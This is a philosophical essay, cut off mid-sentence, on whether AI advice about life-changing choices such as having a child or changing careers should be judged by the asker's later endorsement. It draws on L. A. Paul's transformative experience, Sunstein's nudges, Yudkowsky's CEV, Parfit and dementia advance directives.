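# Life-changing choices and the standard of later endorsement for AI answers

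## What does it mean to judge an answer by later endorsement?

An endorsement standard counts an answer as good if the person concerned would approve of it under stated conditions, such as after reflection. It is a natural proposal for questions that have no answer key. For example, a healthy woman of 32 without children, whose partner is willing and who can afford a child, might ask an AI system whether she should have one. A lawyer settled in his practice might ask whether to retrain as a nurse. Either choice may change what the person cares about. If it does, the person who looks back on the answer will hold different values from the person who asked for it, so an endorsement standard has to specify whose approval counts.

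Parts of both questions have correct answers. Fertility at 32, the length of a nursing course and a nurse's pay are matters of fact, so anyone can check what the system says about them. It is harder to judge whether one life would be better for this person than the other. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well (pleasure, getting what one wants and achievement all have defenders), and advice based on one theory may be bad advice according to another. People who ask such questions are usually told to work out the answer themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work started much of the current debate, describes the usual procedure in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). Guides for prospective parents tell readers to ask how they see themselves in five and ten years, whether they would be content as a mother or father, and whether they are ready for the tradeoffs.

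Endorsement suits questions of this kind because it respects the asker, by letting her approval, rather than the adviser's taste, decide. It also needs no agreed theory of the good. An adviser with no view on whether pleasure matters more than achievement can still look for an answer the lawyer would approve of.

This idea has a looser and a stricter version. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) takes the looser view in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, treating welfare as the goal and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it. On this view, someone can approve of a choice that was bad for her. On the strict view, her approval is what makes the answer good, so she can't be wrong about whether it was good. Only the strict view avoids the need for a theory of the good, since the looser one needs some other account of welfare for cases where the test fails.

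### Three versions of the standard

"Would approve" leaves open when the person approves and with what knowledge. At least three versions are in use:

- **Present endorsement:** what the asker approves of now, with the beliefs she has.
- **Informed endorsement:** what she would approve of now if she had better information and reasoned better, her values staying as they are.
- **Later endorsement:** what she will approve of after living with the choice.

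A simple example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows how present, informed and later endorsement relate when a person's values don't change. Fred wants a diamond. It is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for A. Present endorsement therefore favours A. Informed endorsement favours B, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Later endorsement also favours B, because he would be disappointed on opening A and satisfied on opening B. All three agree once somebody tells Fred the truth, because he wants the diamond throughout.

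(The agreement needs "better information" to include how things turn out. If it means only better odds, Fred can take a sensible gamble, lose, and wish he hadn't, with no change in what he wants.)

A choice can change what a person values. In *The Transformative Experience* (2014), a talk, Paul imagines a person who loves her child-free life and doesn't want children. Paul supposes that all the research and testimony agree that she would rate parenthood far above her present life once she became a parent. If the woman of 32 is in that position, present endorsement favours staying childless. Informed endorsement may favour it too, because she can learn from the research that she would come to want parenthood and still prefer not to become a person who wants it. If she has the child, later endorsement favours having had it. These verdicts differ even though nobody has a false belief. Paul worries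 that a person who simply maximised expected satisfaction would have to discard her current preferences for those of a self she doesn't identify with, which Paul calls a kind of self-alienation.

### Transformative experience

Paul calls what happens to the parent in that story a transformative experience, and her best-known illustration is a one-time offer to become a vampire. In her version for Oxford University Press, *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), the bite is painless. You would gain immortal strength, speed and a range of new sense experiences, but you would also drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. All your friends have already accepted. They love it and would never go back, but they can't explain it to a human. Paul claims that you cannot rationally accept or refuse on the basis of what vampire life would be like for you, because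 you can't know that until you are a vampire.

The example combines two kinds of change. *Epistemic transformation* is gaining knowledge of what something is like that only the experience itself can give. *Personal transformation* is a change in a person's core preferences, values or way of seeing their life. Paul uses "transformative experience" only for an experience that brings about both. In her later summary of the theory, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she explains that the first leads to the second, because finding out what the experience is like gives people new material to imagine and reason with, which changes what they care about. Paul adds that, strictly speaking, someone who changes in this way remains the same person. "Earlier self" and "later self" therefore refer to one person before and after their values change.

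Epistemic transformation often happens without personal transformation. Someone who has never tasted durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, cannot choose between it and pineapple at breakfast by asking which taste she prefers. If she orders the durian, she learns how it tastes and her life goes on as before. Values can also change without a very new experience. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports an argument by the philosopher R. A. Briggs that the problem for rational choice comes from changing preferences themselves, and that preferences can change without a transformative experience. That seems right for endorsement standards too. A slow change over fifteen years in what the lawyer cares about would separate informed from later endorsement just as much as a sudden conversion would.

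Paul and her critics disagree about whether having a first child is epistemically transformative. Paul compares a childless person to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she doesn't know what it is like or, Paul adds, whether she will find it joyous or frightening. Critics think people can know more than that about parenthood before they have a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees and that someone good at imagining can use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent.

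Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough experience of that sort may already have been transformed, in which case having a first child would not be transformative for her. This protects the definition, but it means the same question can pose Paul's problem for one asker and not for another. For example, a lawyer who nursed a dying parent for a year knows a good deal more about the work than one who has never spent a night on a ward.

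Informed endorsement assumes that the woman could be given all the relevant information without changing her values. Where Paul is right, this may be impossible, because some of that information comes only with having the child and brings new values with it. We could instead require only that she be as informed as anyone can be beforehand, using statistics, testimony and what she can imagine from them. That standard is usable, but weaker than the phrase "with full information" suggests.

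### Changes that leave values alone

A person may disagree with her earlier self because she has learned something, even if her values are the same. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) describe someone choosing between two lottery tickets. He is indifferent until he learns that the left one is the winner, and then he prefers it. This new preference derives from his existing wish for a winning ticket. They call a preference fundamental when no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Their example of a change that looks deeper is someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant.

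From outside, the two kinds of change can be impossible to tell apart. Strohmaier and Messerli put figures on a university application, and the lawyer's application to a nursing course can borrow them: effort followed by a place is worth 20, effort followed by rejection is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. With a 40 per cent chance of a place, the expected value of applying is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

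so he applies. Suppose he then learns that the chance is really 20 per cent. The value drops to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and he doesn't apply. Or suppose the chance stays at 40 per cent but nursing has lost its appeal, so that effort followed by a place is worth only 5 to him. The value is now 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−10), which is −4 again. An observer sees the same refusal. But telling the earlier lawyer the true odds would have been enough to talk him out of applying, whereas no fact about the course would have made him value it at 5.

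Mood is easier to set aside. After sleeping badly for a week, the lawyer may want to leave the law, and the following Monday he may want to stay. What he cares about hasn't changed, so anyone who wants his verdict should ask him in a different week, or more than once.

Weakness of will is different because the person acts against values that don't change. Sunstein describes Ted, who smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. His government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, quits, and is glad. He would have welcomed that result beforehand, so present and later endorsement agree, and only his behaviour conflicted with his values. Such cases may be common. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. He calls this a preliminary test, and the question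 began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which could have raised the figure.

Real decisions mix all of these. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul describe someone who considers a career in finance in order to give the money away, but fears she will lose that commitment once she is there. If she did lose it, she might not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether new arguments had persuaded her or she was rationalising self-interest picked up from the people around her.

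A sceptic could go further and argue that, despite appearances, our basic values never change, only our information about the world. Strohmaier and Messerli take this view seriously but reject it, and the more natural reading is that some people come to want different things. If the sceptic is right, every disagreement between an earlier and a later self comes down to something one of them didn't know. The woman of 32 would then be in Fred's position, though the missing information is more complicated. The view is hard to refute because one can always say that the child wanted excitement and respect and later found better ways to get them, even if tax accountancy seems an unlikely source of excitement.

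### Where the idea came from

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler put an endorsement standard at the centre of their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is something, such as a reminder, a warning or a default setting, that steers people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They wrote that nudges should aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the book, emphasises that the judge is the person being nudged, not the planner who designed the nudge. Sunstein accepts the charge of paternalism in a mild form, and offers the rule as a limit on what paternalists may do. His model is a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but leaves the driver to choose the destination.

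The comparison works for most nudges. A heart patient who wants to take his pills but sometimes forgets is glad when his doctor sends text reminders. But the woman and the lawyer are asking which goal to choose, and pursuing it may change what they want. Sunstein recognizes this difficulty and asks whether the judgment that matters is the one before the nudge or the one after. His example is Jonathan, who liked talking on the phone while driving, stopped because of vivid warnings, and now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein also concedes that when people would be content with either of two results, the rule does not determine which to choose.

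Sugden (2018), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, accuses the book of switching between two interpretations of its test. Sunstein describes one as covering people with self-control problems and the other as appealing to "latent" preferences, those a person would act on if free of error. These correspond roughly to present and informed endorsement, while Jonathan's gladness is later endorsement. The phrase "as judged by themselves" fits all three, but this ambiguity does little harm when the subject is pills.

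Yudkowsky's 2004 essay had already gone further in one respect, by building change into the standard. It is an early work on AI and concerns what goal to give a hypothetical AI far more powerful than its makers, not how developers instruct their systems today. Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should do what humankind would want under several idealised conditions. One is that people "knew more", which covers Fred and the boxes. Another is that they "thought faster", which covers the better plan someone would find after another week on the problem.

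The conditions so far describe informed endorsement, but two more let the values themselves develop. First, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense. The second condition is that people "had grown up farther together". The AI should model how they would develop in one another's company rather than in isolation.

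The earlier self keeps some control over this. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count, and Yudkowsky also considers how far the result is from where the person started. He calls the distance short if she would readily agree once someone explained the result, medium if she would first need long education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He allowed only short distances when one human helps another, so if the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought different precautions applied to a superhuman AI. The scheme was provisional, and Yudkowsky called the essay "already obsolete" in its own text.

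Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from the two cases because the growth it relies on is hypothetical. The AI works out how people would develop and consults the result before acting. The woman's growth would be real, and it would depend on her decision, because she would develop differently if she raised a child than if she did not. Yudkowsky did consider futures that depend on decisions people have not yet made, and he wanted the AI to leave those options open and wait for the decision, but the woman of 32 is asking for help making such a decision.

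## Is the person after the change a better judge than the person before it?

If the woman of 32 has a child, she will know things about parenthood at 40 that she doesn't know now. This is the most obvious reason to prefer her later verdict to her present one. Its strength depends on how much she could find out beforehand, and on whether becoming a parent also changes the values she judges by.

### Paul's argument

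Paul starts from the standard account of rational choice. You list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a value and a probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value to you. Nobody does this precisely, and Paul asks only for rough figures. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

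1. Prospective parents usually decide by asking what having a child would be like for them.
2. So the value they need depends largely on what it is like, including the feelings, beliefs and desires that the child will cause.
3. Nobody can know what this is like before having a first child.
4. So a childless person has no rational basis for giving the outcome any value, even a rough one.
5. Without that value she can't work out the expected value of having a child, or compare it with the expected value of staying childless.

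The conclusion applies equally to someone who decides against having a child. Paul claims only that neither choice is rational if the person makes it on this basis, not that either choice is wrong.

Most of the dispute is about steps 3 and 4. Even if someone told Mary, in her black-and-white room, that she would feel joy on seeing red, she wouldn't know what that joy would be like or how intense it would be. She might guess correctly, but Paul doesn't think a lucky guess gives her a reason to leave the room.

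Decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance don't solve Paul's problem. They are designed for cases where you don't know how likely the outcomes are, whereas in Paul's cases you don't know how good or bad an outcome would be. One such rule is "maximin", which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in the Midwest can use it to choose the plain steak over the strange seafood, because she knows roughly how bad a chewy fish dinner is. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite, a yeast spread, can't use it to choose between Vegemite and marmalade. She knows that Vegemite might be delicious or disgusting, but not how delicious or how disgusting.

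A prospective parent does know some things, such as what a child costs. Paul replies that the unknown part of having a child might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything the parent knows, including the cost.

If this is right, thinking harder has limited value. The woman could spend another six months on the decision and get better estimates of childcare fees and her partner's hours, but she still wouldn't know what matters most to the decision. Her verdict after reflection could therefore be calm and consistent but have little basis.

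The argument also relies on a particular view of decision theory. Villiger's (2024) survey article *Transformative Experience* identifies three assumptions behind it: that values are real mental states which a person consults when deliberating, that what an outcome is like to experience is central to its value, and that she has to find this out by imagining the outcome. Many economists reject the first assumption. They consider a choice rational if the person's preferences meet certain formal conditions, so a woman who prefers to have a child doesn't need to justify that preference with a calculation. This may be a good defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help somebody who is asking because she doesn't know what she prefers. She needs evidence, which most of Paul's critics think she can get.

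### What she can find out beforehand

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) offers herself as a counterexample to step 3. Her feelings for her sister, who is seven years younger, were at times parental. She also watched a close friend raise a first baby, and loved that baby in a way she had not loved a baby before. Having her own child brought no great revelation, and she reports that "loving my child feels much as I imagined it would".

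She also distinguishes not knowing which outcome you will get from not knowing what it would be like. A woman can't know in advance whether she will have postpartum depression, or whether her baby will sleep. But she may have a good idea of what either would be like, for example because she has been depressed before. The first kind of ignorance is ordinary uncertainty, which a person can handle by assigning probabilities. Paul needs the stronger claim that the woman can't know what any of the outcomes would be like.

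One case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but I expect Paul's defenders to question this one. Harman compared her forecast with the result after becoming a parent, and people may remember foreseeing more than they did.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblances to familiar experiences give us partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to estimate how desirable we would find it. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) model how people make such estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows red and green grapes and comes across a yellow one. He can reasonably expect it to taste something like the others, so he can rationally try it. If he had never eaten a grape, he could use what he knows about other fruit.

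This seems right for grapes. However, the method only works if he puts the new thing in the right category, which is easy with a yellow grape because it looks like a grape. Paul and Harman disagree about whether having a child belongs in the same category as helping to bring up a younger sister or in a category of its own, so the model can't settle their dispute.

Paul answers Harman that someone with similar enough experience has already been transformed. This makes the claim hard to test, because Paul can set aside anyone who forecasts parenthood accurately as already transformed. It also weakens the position in the original paper, which grouped much younger siblings with babysitting and nephews as experiences that differ in kind from having a child of one's own. In practice, an adviser would have to ask the woman what relevant experience she has before deciding how much she can know.

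Kind argues that imagination might fill some of the gap, but Nomy Arpaly thinks our imaginations are "crappy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Important details often don't occur to us. For example, most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. We also overrate our ability to imagine, and then dismiss people who could correct us, as when a family refuses to believe a relative's account of her depression.

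If Arpaly is right, somebody can remove part of the woman's ignorance by telling her the details. But until somebody does, it makes little difference to her whether knowing is impossible in principle or she just lacks the imagination. Both replies are also weaker for extreme cases, such as gaining or losing a sense, where the person may have no similar experience to draw on.

Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative choices are especially hard to forecast. It doesn't show that people forecast either kind well, and predicting how you will feel is different from predicting what you will care about.

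### Knowing the value without knowing what it's like

Harman's other reply would work even if she were wrong about all of this. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. Each tells you that it gave them an amazing experience, unlike anything they had anticipated. They are all glad they opened it, don't seem deluded, and appear to be living more fulfilling lives. Harman argues that you can know from this that the experience is worth having, even though you know nothing specific about what it is like.

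Harman applies this to Cecile, who can't imagine being as devoted to anyone as parents seem to be. Cecile can ask parents, and older people without children, what has been good and bad in their lives. A well-informed adviser might tell her that most people with her personality, in her situation, have richer lives because they have children. Harman concedes that people may not be frank with Cecile, for example about how hard breastfeeding can be. This would make her evidence worse, but it wouldn't make it irrational for her to act on it.

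In terms of the formula, testimony replaces the missing value with an estimate. To invent some figures, suppose that 70 per cent of parents like Cecile value parenthood at 10 and 30 per cent at −5. Then her expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5,

and if she values a childless life at 4, she should have the child. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, also thinks that decision theory can be reformulated to meet Paul's challenges.

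Paul anticipates a version of this and thinks it has a serious drawback. In her example, Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one solely because statistics indicate that most people who do are worse off. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should play no part. In later replies, Paul argues that authenticity requires the person choosing to assign the value herself, so borrowing other people's values isn't enough.

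I think Sally seems bizarre mainly because she has ignored evidence about herself. Her longing for a child could help her judge which parents she resembles. Sharadin (2015) makes roughly this point in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*. Imagining life with a child may be a poor guide to what it will be like, but how she feels as she imagines it reveals her present attitude, and that attitude will affect how she responds to having a child.

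Sharadin's main argument is that what an experience is like for someone depends on its ordinary, describable features and on what the person is like, and that we can often know both. For example, "supertasters" have unusually many and sensitive taste buds and tend to dislike strong flavours. A supertaster who hears that Vegemite is very salty can predict that she won't enjoy it, without knowing how it tastes. Sharadin thinks similar regularities hold for parenthood. Researchers have linked depression in parents to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and those disorders to more stress and lower well-being in the parents. So someone who is depressed has some reason, though not a decisive one, to expect parenthood to be bad for her.

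Sharadin grants Paul that what parenthood is like might outweigh everything else. But if it does, he argues, the woman only needs to know whether it will be positive or negative, not how positive. That doesn't seem to be enough, because she likes her present life. Both that life and parenthood may be good, and knowing that parenthood would be good doesn't tell her which is better.

Parenthood might change her so that facts about her present self are no longer a guide. Sharadin replies that we can often predict this change too. For example, adopting a puppy may make a selfish person less selfish, but it won't make them an altruist. We can therefore predict how the experience will strike the person she is likely to be afterwards. That may well be true, but it would only be a prediction of her later verdict. The same goes for the figures I gave Cecile, which came from people who were already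 parents. The woman can learn from testimony and statistics what she would probably think later, but she still needs a reason to let that decide the matter now.

She also may not know which statistics apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Sarah Moss in defence of Paul's claim that we can't know beforehand. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Then a woman who plans to decline one doesn't know that her chance is 50 per cent. Nor does a woman who hasn't decided, because she can't rule out that she will decline one. With parenthood, the trait that makes someone an exception may be one that nobody has identified.

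Moss's argument is about knowledge, though, and expected value only requires probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence. A patient who hears that an operation succeeds in 80 per cent of cases can't rule out belonging to some unusual group either, and it would be odd to call him irrational for going ahead. I take the argument as a reason to look for narrower groups and to treat the resulting figures as tentative.

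### What reading many testimonies would add

Suppose the woman asks an AI system that has read a great many accounts by parents and non-parents. If it used them well, it could help in several of the ways Paul's critics describe. It could look for people who resemble her more closely than her friends do. It could supply details she wouldn't have thought to ask about, including ones people are reluctant to mention face to face. It might also notice when a parent's praise for parenthood rests only on love for a particular child, which Harman thinks can distort testimony.

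An AI that has read a million accounts still could not give her the experience. Mary had read everything about colour, and on Paul's view she still didn't know what red was like. Averaging a million accounts instead of ten reduces the effect of one parent's bad week, but if becoming a parent inclines nearly everyone to recommend it, the larger average will be just as biased. The people who write about their lives may also differ from those who don't. If the trait that makes this woman exceptional never appears in anybody's account, more accounts won't reveal it.

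### The case for the later self

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is better than another if all or nearly all people who have experienced both prefer it. He called these people competent judges. At 40, with a child of seven, the woman will have lived both with and without a child, but so far she has only lived without one. After five years on the wards, the lawyer will know both jobs. It seems strange to consult such judges about pleasures but not about lives.

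Harman draws on Mill in another way. She thinks parenthood offers a deep kind of meaning that may be worth having even if it lowers everyday happiness. If so, surveys of everyday happiness would not measure this meaning, and parents might be in the best position to report it.

But the later self hasn't quite lived both lives. A 40-year-old mother who remembers being childless at 30 has no experience of being childless at 40. Harman makes the related point that each of us knows only one of the two paths from experience. There is also a selection problem, because only people who became parents can compare parenthood with what came before, and many of them expected to like it. People who stayed childless because they expected to hate parenthood can't report whether they were right.

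Mill's judges had to have tried both pleasures and also be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying them. A parent who no longer sees the appeal of a free weekend may fail the second condition. Mill knew that some people give up what he called the higher pleasures for lower ones as they get older, and he argued that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher. He did not count their preference as evidence, even though they had experienced both, so on his account a verdict isn't better just because it comes later.

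### Learning and changing at the same time

If a drug's only effect were to make people approve of having taken it, everyone who took it would recommend it. They would be sincere, and they would have experienced life both with and without the drug. But their recommendations would give you no reason to take it, because the drug would have produced their approval without teaching them anything or doing them any other good.

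You couldn't tell this drug from Harman's box by the verdicts alone. Her example is convincing because she adds that the people who opened the box appear to be living more fulfilling lives, and an observer can partly check this without relying on their approval.

Parenthood isn't like the drug, since parents learn a great deal. But they also change as they learn, and their single later verdict reflects both. Suppose that at 32 the woman values her childless life at 6 and guesses that parenthood would be worth 3. At 40, as a mother, she values parenthood at 8 and still values the childless life at 6. This assumes that one scale works for both selves, which is disputed. The five-point rise in how she values parenthood could come from what she learned, how she changed, or both.

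- If learning accounts for four of them and changed values for one, then full information would have raised her estimate at 32 from 3 to 7. This is above 6, so by her own earlier values she should have the child.
- If learning accounts for two and changed values for three, full information would have raised her estimate only to 5. By her earlier values she should stay childless.

In both cases she says 8, so we can't tell from the later verdict what her earlier self would have chosen with the same information. If, as Paul argues, her new values come partly from what she learns, there may be no clean way to divide the five points between the two.

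In some cases, it is easier to separate what people learned from the change in what they approve of. If the drug wears off, we can ask its takers again once they remember the experience but no longer have the artificial approval. A lawyer who works as a nurse for three years and then returns to law is in a somewhat similar position, because his old tastes may return while he still knows what nursing is like. I can't think of a comparable way to reverse the effects of becoming a parent.

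We can also ask people for their reasons. If a mother says she had expected to lose all her friends and didn't, her earlier self would have wanted to know this. If she says she can't see why she ever cared about travelling, this sounds more like a change in taste. Most answers will be less clear. Someone who says "I had no idea I could love anyone this much" might be reporting a discovery about herself, a new attachment, or both.

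The later self is often better informed, but it isn't neutral. An adviser who reports only that most parents are glad they had children leaves out how much of that gladness comes from what the parents learned.

### The case for the earlier self

The woman of 32 has to make the decision, and she can make it only with the values she has now. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a well-known example of someone who goes further, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he worries that his ideals will fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think "that I cease to exist".

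The nobleman has a reasonable case for distrusting his later self. He expects to change his mind because he has become rich, not because he has heard a better argument. In this respect, wealth would act on him rather like the drug. A man who owns an estate tends to find reasons for keeping it, whether or not they are good.

Some philosophers take the remark about ceasing to exist more seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Chan's (2019) distinction between being literally the same person and having the same practical identity, meaning one's core preferences, goals and way of living. Chan holds that self-interest depends on practical identity. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God because the reward is infinite happiness. If faith would give the unbeliever a new practical identity, the happiness would go to someone else in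 the sense that matters for self-interest, so he has no self-interested reason to pursue it.

By the same reasoning, if motherhood changed the woman enough, she would have no self-interested reason to care how happy she would be as a mother. This seems too strong to me. People in their thirties pay into pensions they will draw at 75, when their tastes and politics may be quite different, and they usually see this as saving for themselves. The nobleman is better understood as telling his wife whose wishes to follow than as predicting his own death.

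The usual reply to the nobleman is that his ideals may be immature. He is young and has never run an estate, and he may have picked up his socialism from a few friends and books. At 45 he may discover that dividing the land as he planned would ruin the people he meant to help. A document that protects his ideals from corruption would also prevent this discovery from correcting them.

We can test how much depends on the content of the ideals by changing them. Suppose a young nobleman devoted to the privileges of his class notices that men like him often become more generous as they get older. He signs a document to stop his later self from giving any land away, and asks his wife for the same promise. His argument has the same structure, but I doubt that many readers would want her to keep her word. This suggests that some of our sympathy for Parfit's Russian is sympathy for the peasants, who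 have a claim to the land whichever self is right. The woman's decision doesn't have a moral answer of this kind.

The person before the change still has a claim to authority, because the decision is hers and overriding her present values in favor of values she doesn't yet have would need some justification. But this authority doesn't make her a better judge of which life is better. She could be wrong about that, just as the nobleman could be wrong about the land.

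### Advance directives and dementia

The nobleman's wife may one day have to choose between what her husband made her promise and what he later asks her to do. Doctors and families can face a similar choice when a patient has dementia. In an advance directive, people specify the medical treatment they want, or don't want, if they later become unable to decide. The philosopher Eric Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, points to an important objection to following one: by the time it applies, the patient may have lost the desires and values on which she based it.

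The standard example is Margo, whose case Ronald Dworkin discussed. According to Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, an observer named Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known", although dementia had left her badly impaired. Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because such a life would lack things she considered essential, including self-awareness. If she now caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, should her doctors treat it?

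Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in their life as a whole going well by their own standards. Margo still has pleasant experiences, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier judgment on that subject is the only one available, and Dworkin argued that it keeps its authority.

This is harder to accept when the later patient would suffer. Paul Menzel and M. Colette Chandler-Cramer proposed that people should be able to decide in advance to refuse ordinary food and water, as well as medical treatment, if they develop severe dementia. *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it both appealing and unsettling. Respecting the earlier self's autonomy would mean letting a frail patient suffer without knowing why nobody offers her food and water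 any more.

Menzel, in *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia*, replies that directives refusing medical treatment already face the same conflict between a "then-self" and a "now-self", and that since we don't dismiss those directives over it, we shouldn't dismiss directives about feeding either. The demand for consistency is fair, but someone disturbed by the feeding case could meet it by becoming less confident about the medical one.

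In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Emily Walsh writes that philosophers generally hold that a patient's advance directive should be decisive, whereas clinicians tend to give weight to what the patient now prefers. Walsh sides with the clinicians. She argues that dementia is a transformative experience, and that the preferences it produces are legitimate and should count.

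Walsh's critics think she has tried to draw too much from Paul's theory. Ralf Jox, a neurologist and palliative care specialist, thinks in *Living will versus will to live* that her argument fails. The legal scholar Govind Persad, more moderately, concludes in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020) that our reasons for honouring many advance directives still hold even if we think about dementia in Paul's terms. I agree with Persad that calling dementia transformative can't settle the matter by itself. It explains why the earlier and later selves disagree, but Walsh needs a further argument that the later preferences should count.

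Dementia also separates two reasons for listening to the later person that occur together in parenthood. A mother of 40 has learned something from being a parent, and she is the one living the life. A patient with severe dementia has usually lost far more knowledge than she has gained. She may not remember the values behind her directive, and she couldn't compare her present life with her earlier one, so she is not a competent judge in Mill's sense. But she is the one who will be hungry or have pneumonia. If her present wishes should count, it is because of what will happen to her, not because she is a better judge than she was when she signed the directive.

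Paul's comment on Walsh, *Whose Preferences?* (2020), is cautious about whether to follow the preferences of the earlier or the later self. It describes Mrs Black, who once preferred not to receive life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her friends and family. Now she can't recognise them, but she is content and prefers the treatment. Paul stipulates that Mrs Black held no deeper preference throughout that would resolve the conflict, such as a wish always to be treated according to her considered views. In that case, there is no fact about what she prefers that is independent of time, only what she preferred before and what she prefers now.

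This matters for families, because a directive is partly meant to relieve them of having to work out what their relative would have wanted. Paul thinks that they can't rely on it for this after a change as deep as Mrs Black's, and that they shouldn't blame themselves if they can't reconcile her two sets of wishes. Being responsible for her care is different from being responsible for knowing what she would want after such a change, which neither they nor she could have known beforehand. But they still have to accept or refuse the treatment. The directive is good evidence of what Mrs Black wanted when she signed it, but she now wants something else.

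## What if either choice would be endorsed afterwards, or neither?

If only the later self's verdict counted, that would settle Mrs Black's case, because she has already changed and there is only one later self to ask. But the woman of 32 has two possible later selves, one with a child and one without, and they may disagree.

They could disagree even if she knew everything about both futures, including exactly how she would feel at 40 in each. Suppose, with a new set of invented figures, that all her ratings fit on one scale. At 32, she rates having a child 4 and not having one 6. If she has a child, at 40 she will rate having one 9 and not having one 3. If she doesn't, at 40 she will rate having one 4 and not having one 7.

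Whether an AI system tells her to have a child or not to, she will approve of the answer at 40 if she follows it. Both answers are therefore good by the standard of later endorsement, and no further fact about her future would change this.

Leaving out ties, there are four possible patterns:

| Pattern | With a child, she will prefer | Without a child, she will prefer | Answer she would endorse after following it |
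|---|---|---|---|
| Both later selves prefer the child | a child | a child | "Have a child" |
| Both later selves prefer no child | no child | no child | "Don't have a child" |
| Each prefers what it has (self-confirming) | a child | no child | Either |
| Each prefers what it lacks (self-frustrating) | no child | a child | Neither |

So the standard gives a verdict only when her two later selves agree. The ratings above make her choice self-confirming.

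An adviser who told her to toss a coin because both answers are good would not be answering her question. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, discusses a nearly identical case, in which Simone knows that she will strongly prefer whichever life she chooses. He grants that she can't make a decision she will later think bad, but calls this a small consolation, since she wanted to know which life would be better for her. Neither later self would accept that the choice didn't matter, because the mother thinks having a child is better by six points and the childless woman thinks not having one is better by three.

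### Choices that frustrate themselves

A man who grew up in a village gets a job offer in a city. If he moves, he will have plenty to do but few people will know him, and over the years he will come to value familiar neighbours above variety. If he stays, he will take his neighbours for granted and come to value variety and privacy. Either way, he will care most about what he lacks and wish he had made the other choice.

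Some people in this position are misinformed about the other place. The man in the city may have forgotten how dull the village was in February, and a long visit would remind him. His choice is self-frustrating in the relevant sense only if he would still prefer the village when he remembered it accurately.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had, because she will know the book would have met them. Pettigrew takes the term "self-frustrating" for such choices from Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*,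 who use "self-reinforcing" for what this report calls self-confirming choices.

Cheragh has to either write the book or not write it, but both choices fail the standard of later endorsement. An adviser can't do well by this standard either, because Cheragh will later disapprove of any advice she follows and could approve only of advice she ignored.

### The same problem with nudges

Sunstein met this problem when he defended the "as judged by themselves" test. Sunstein sorts nudges into three classes:

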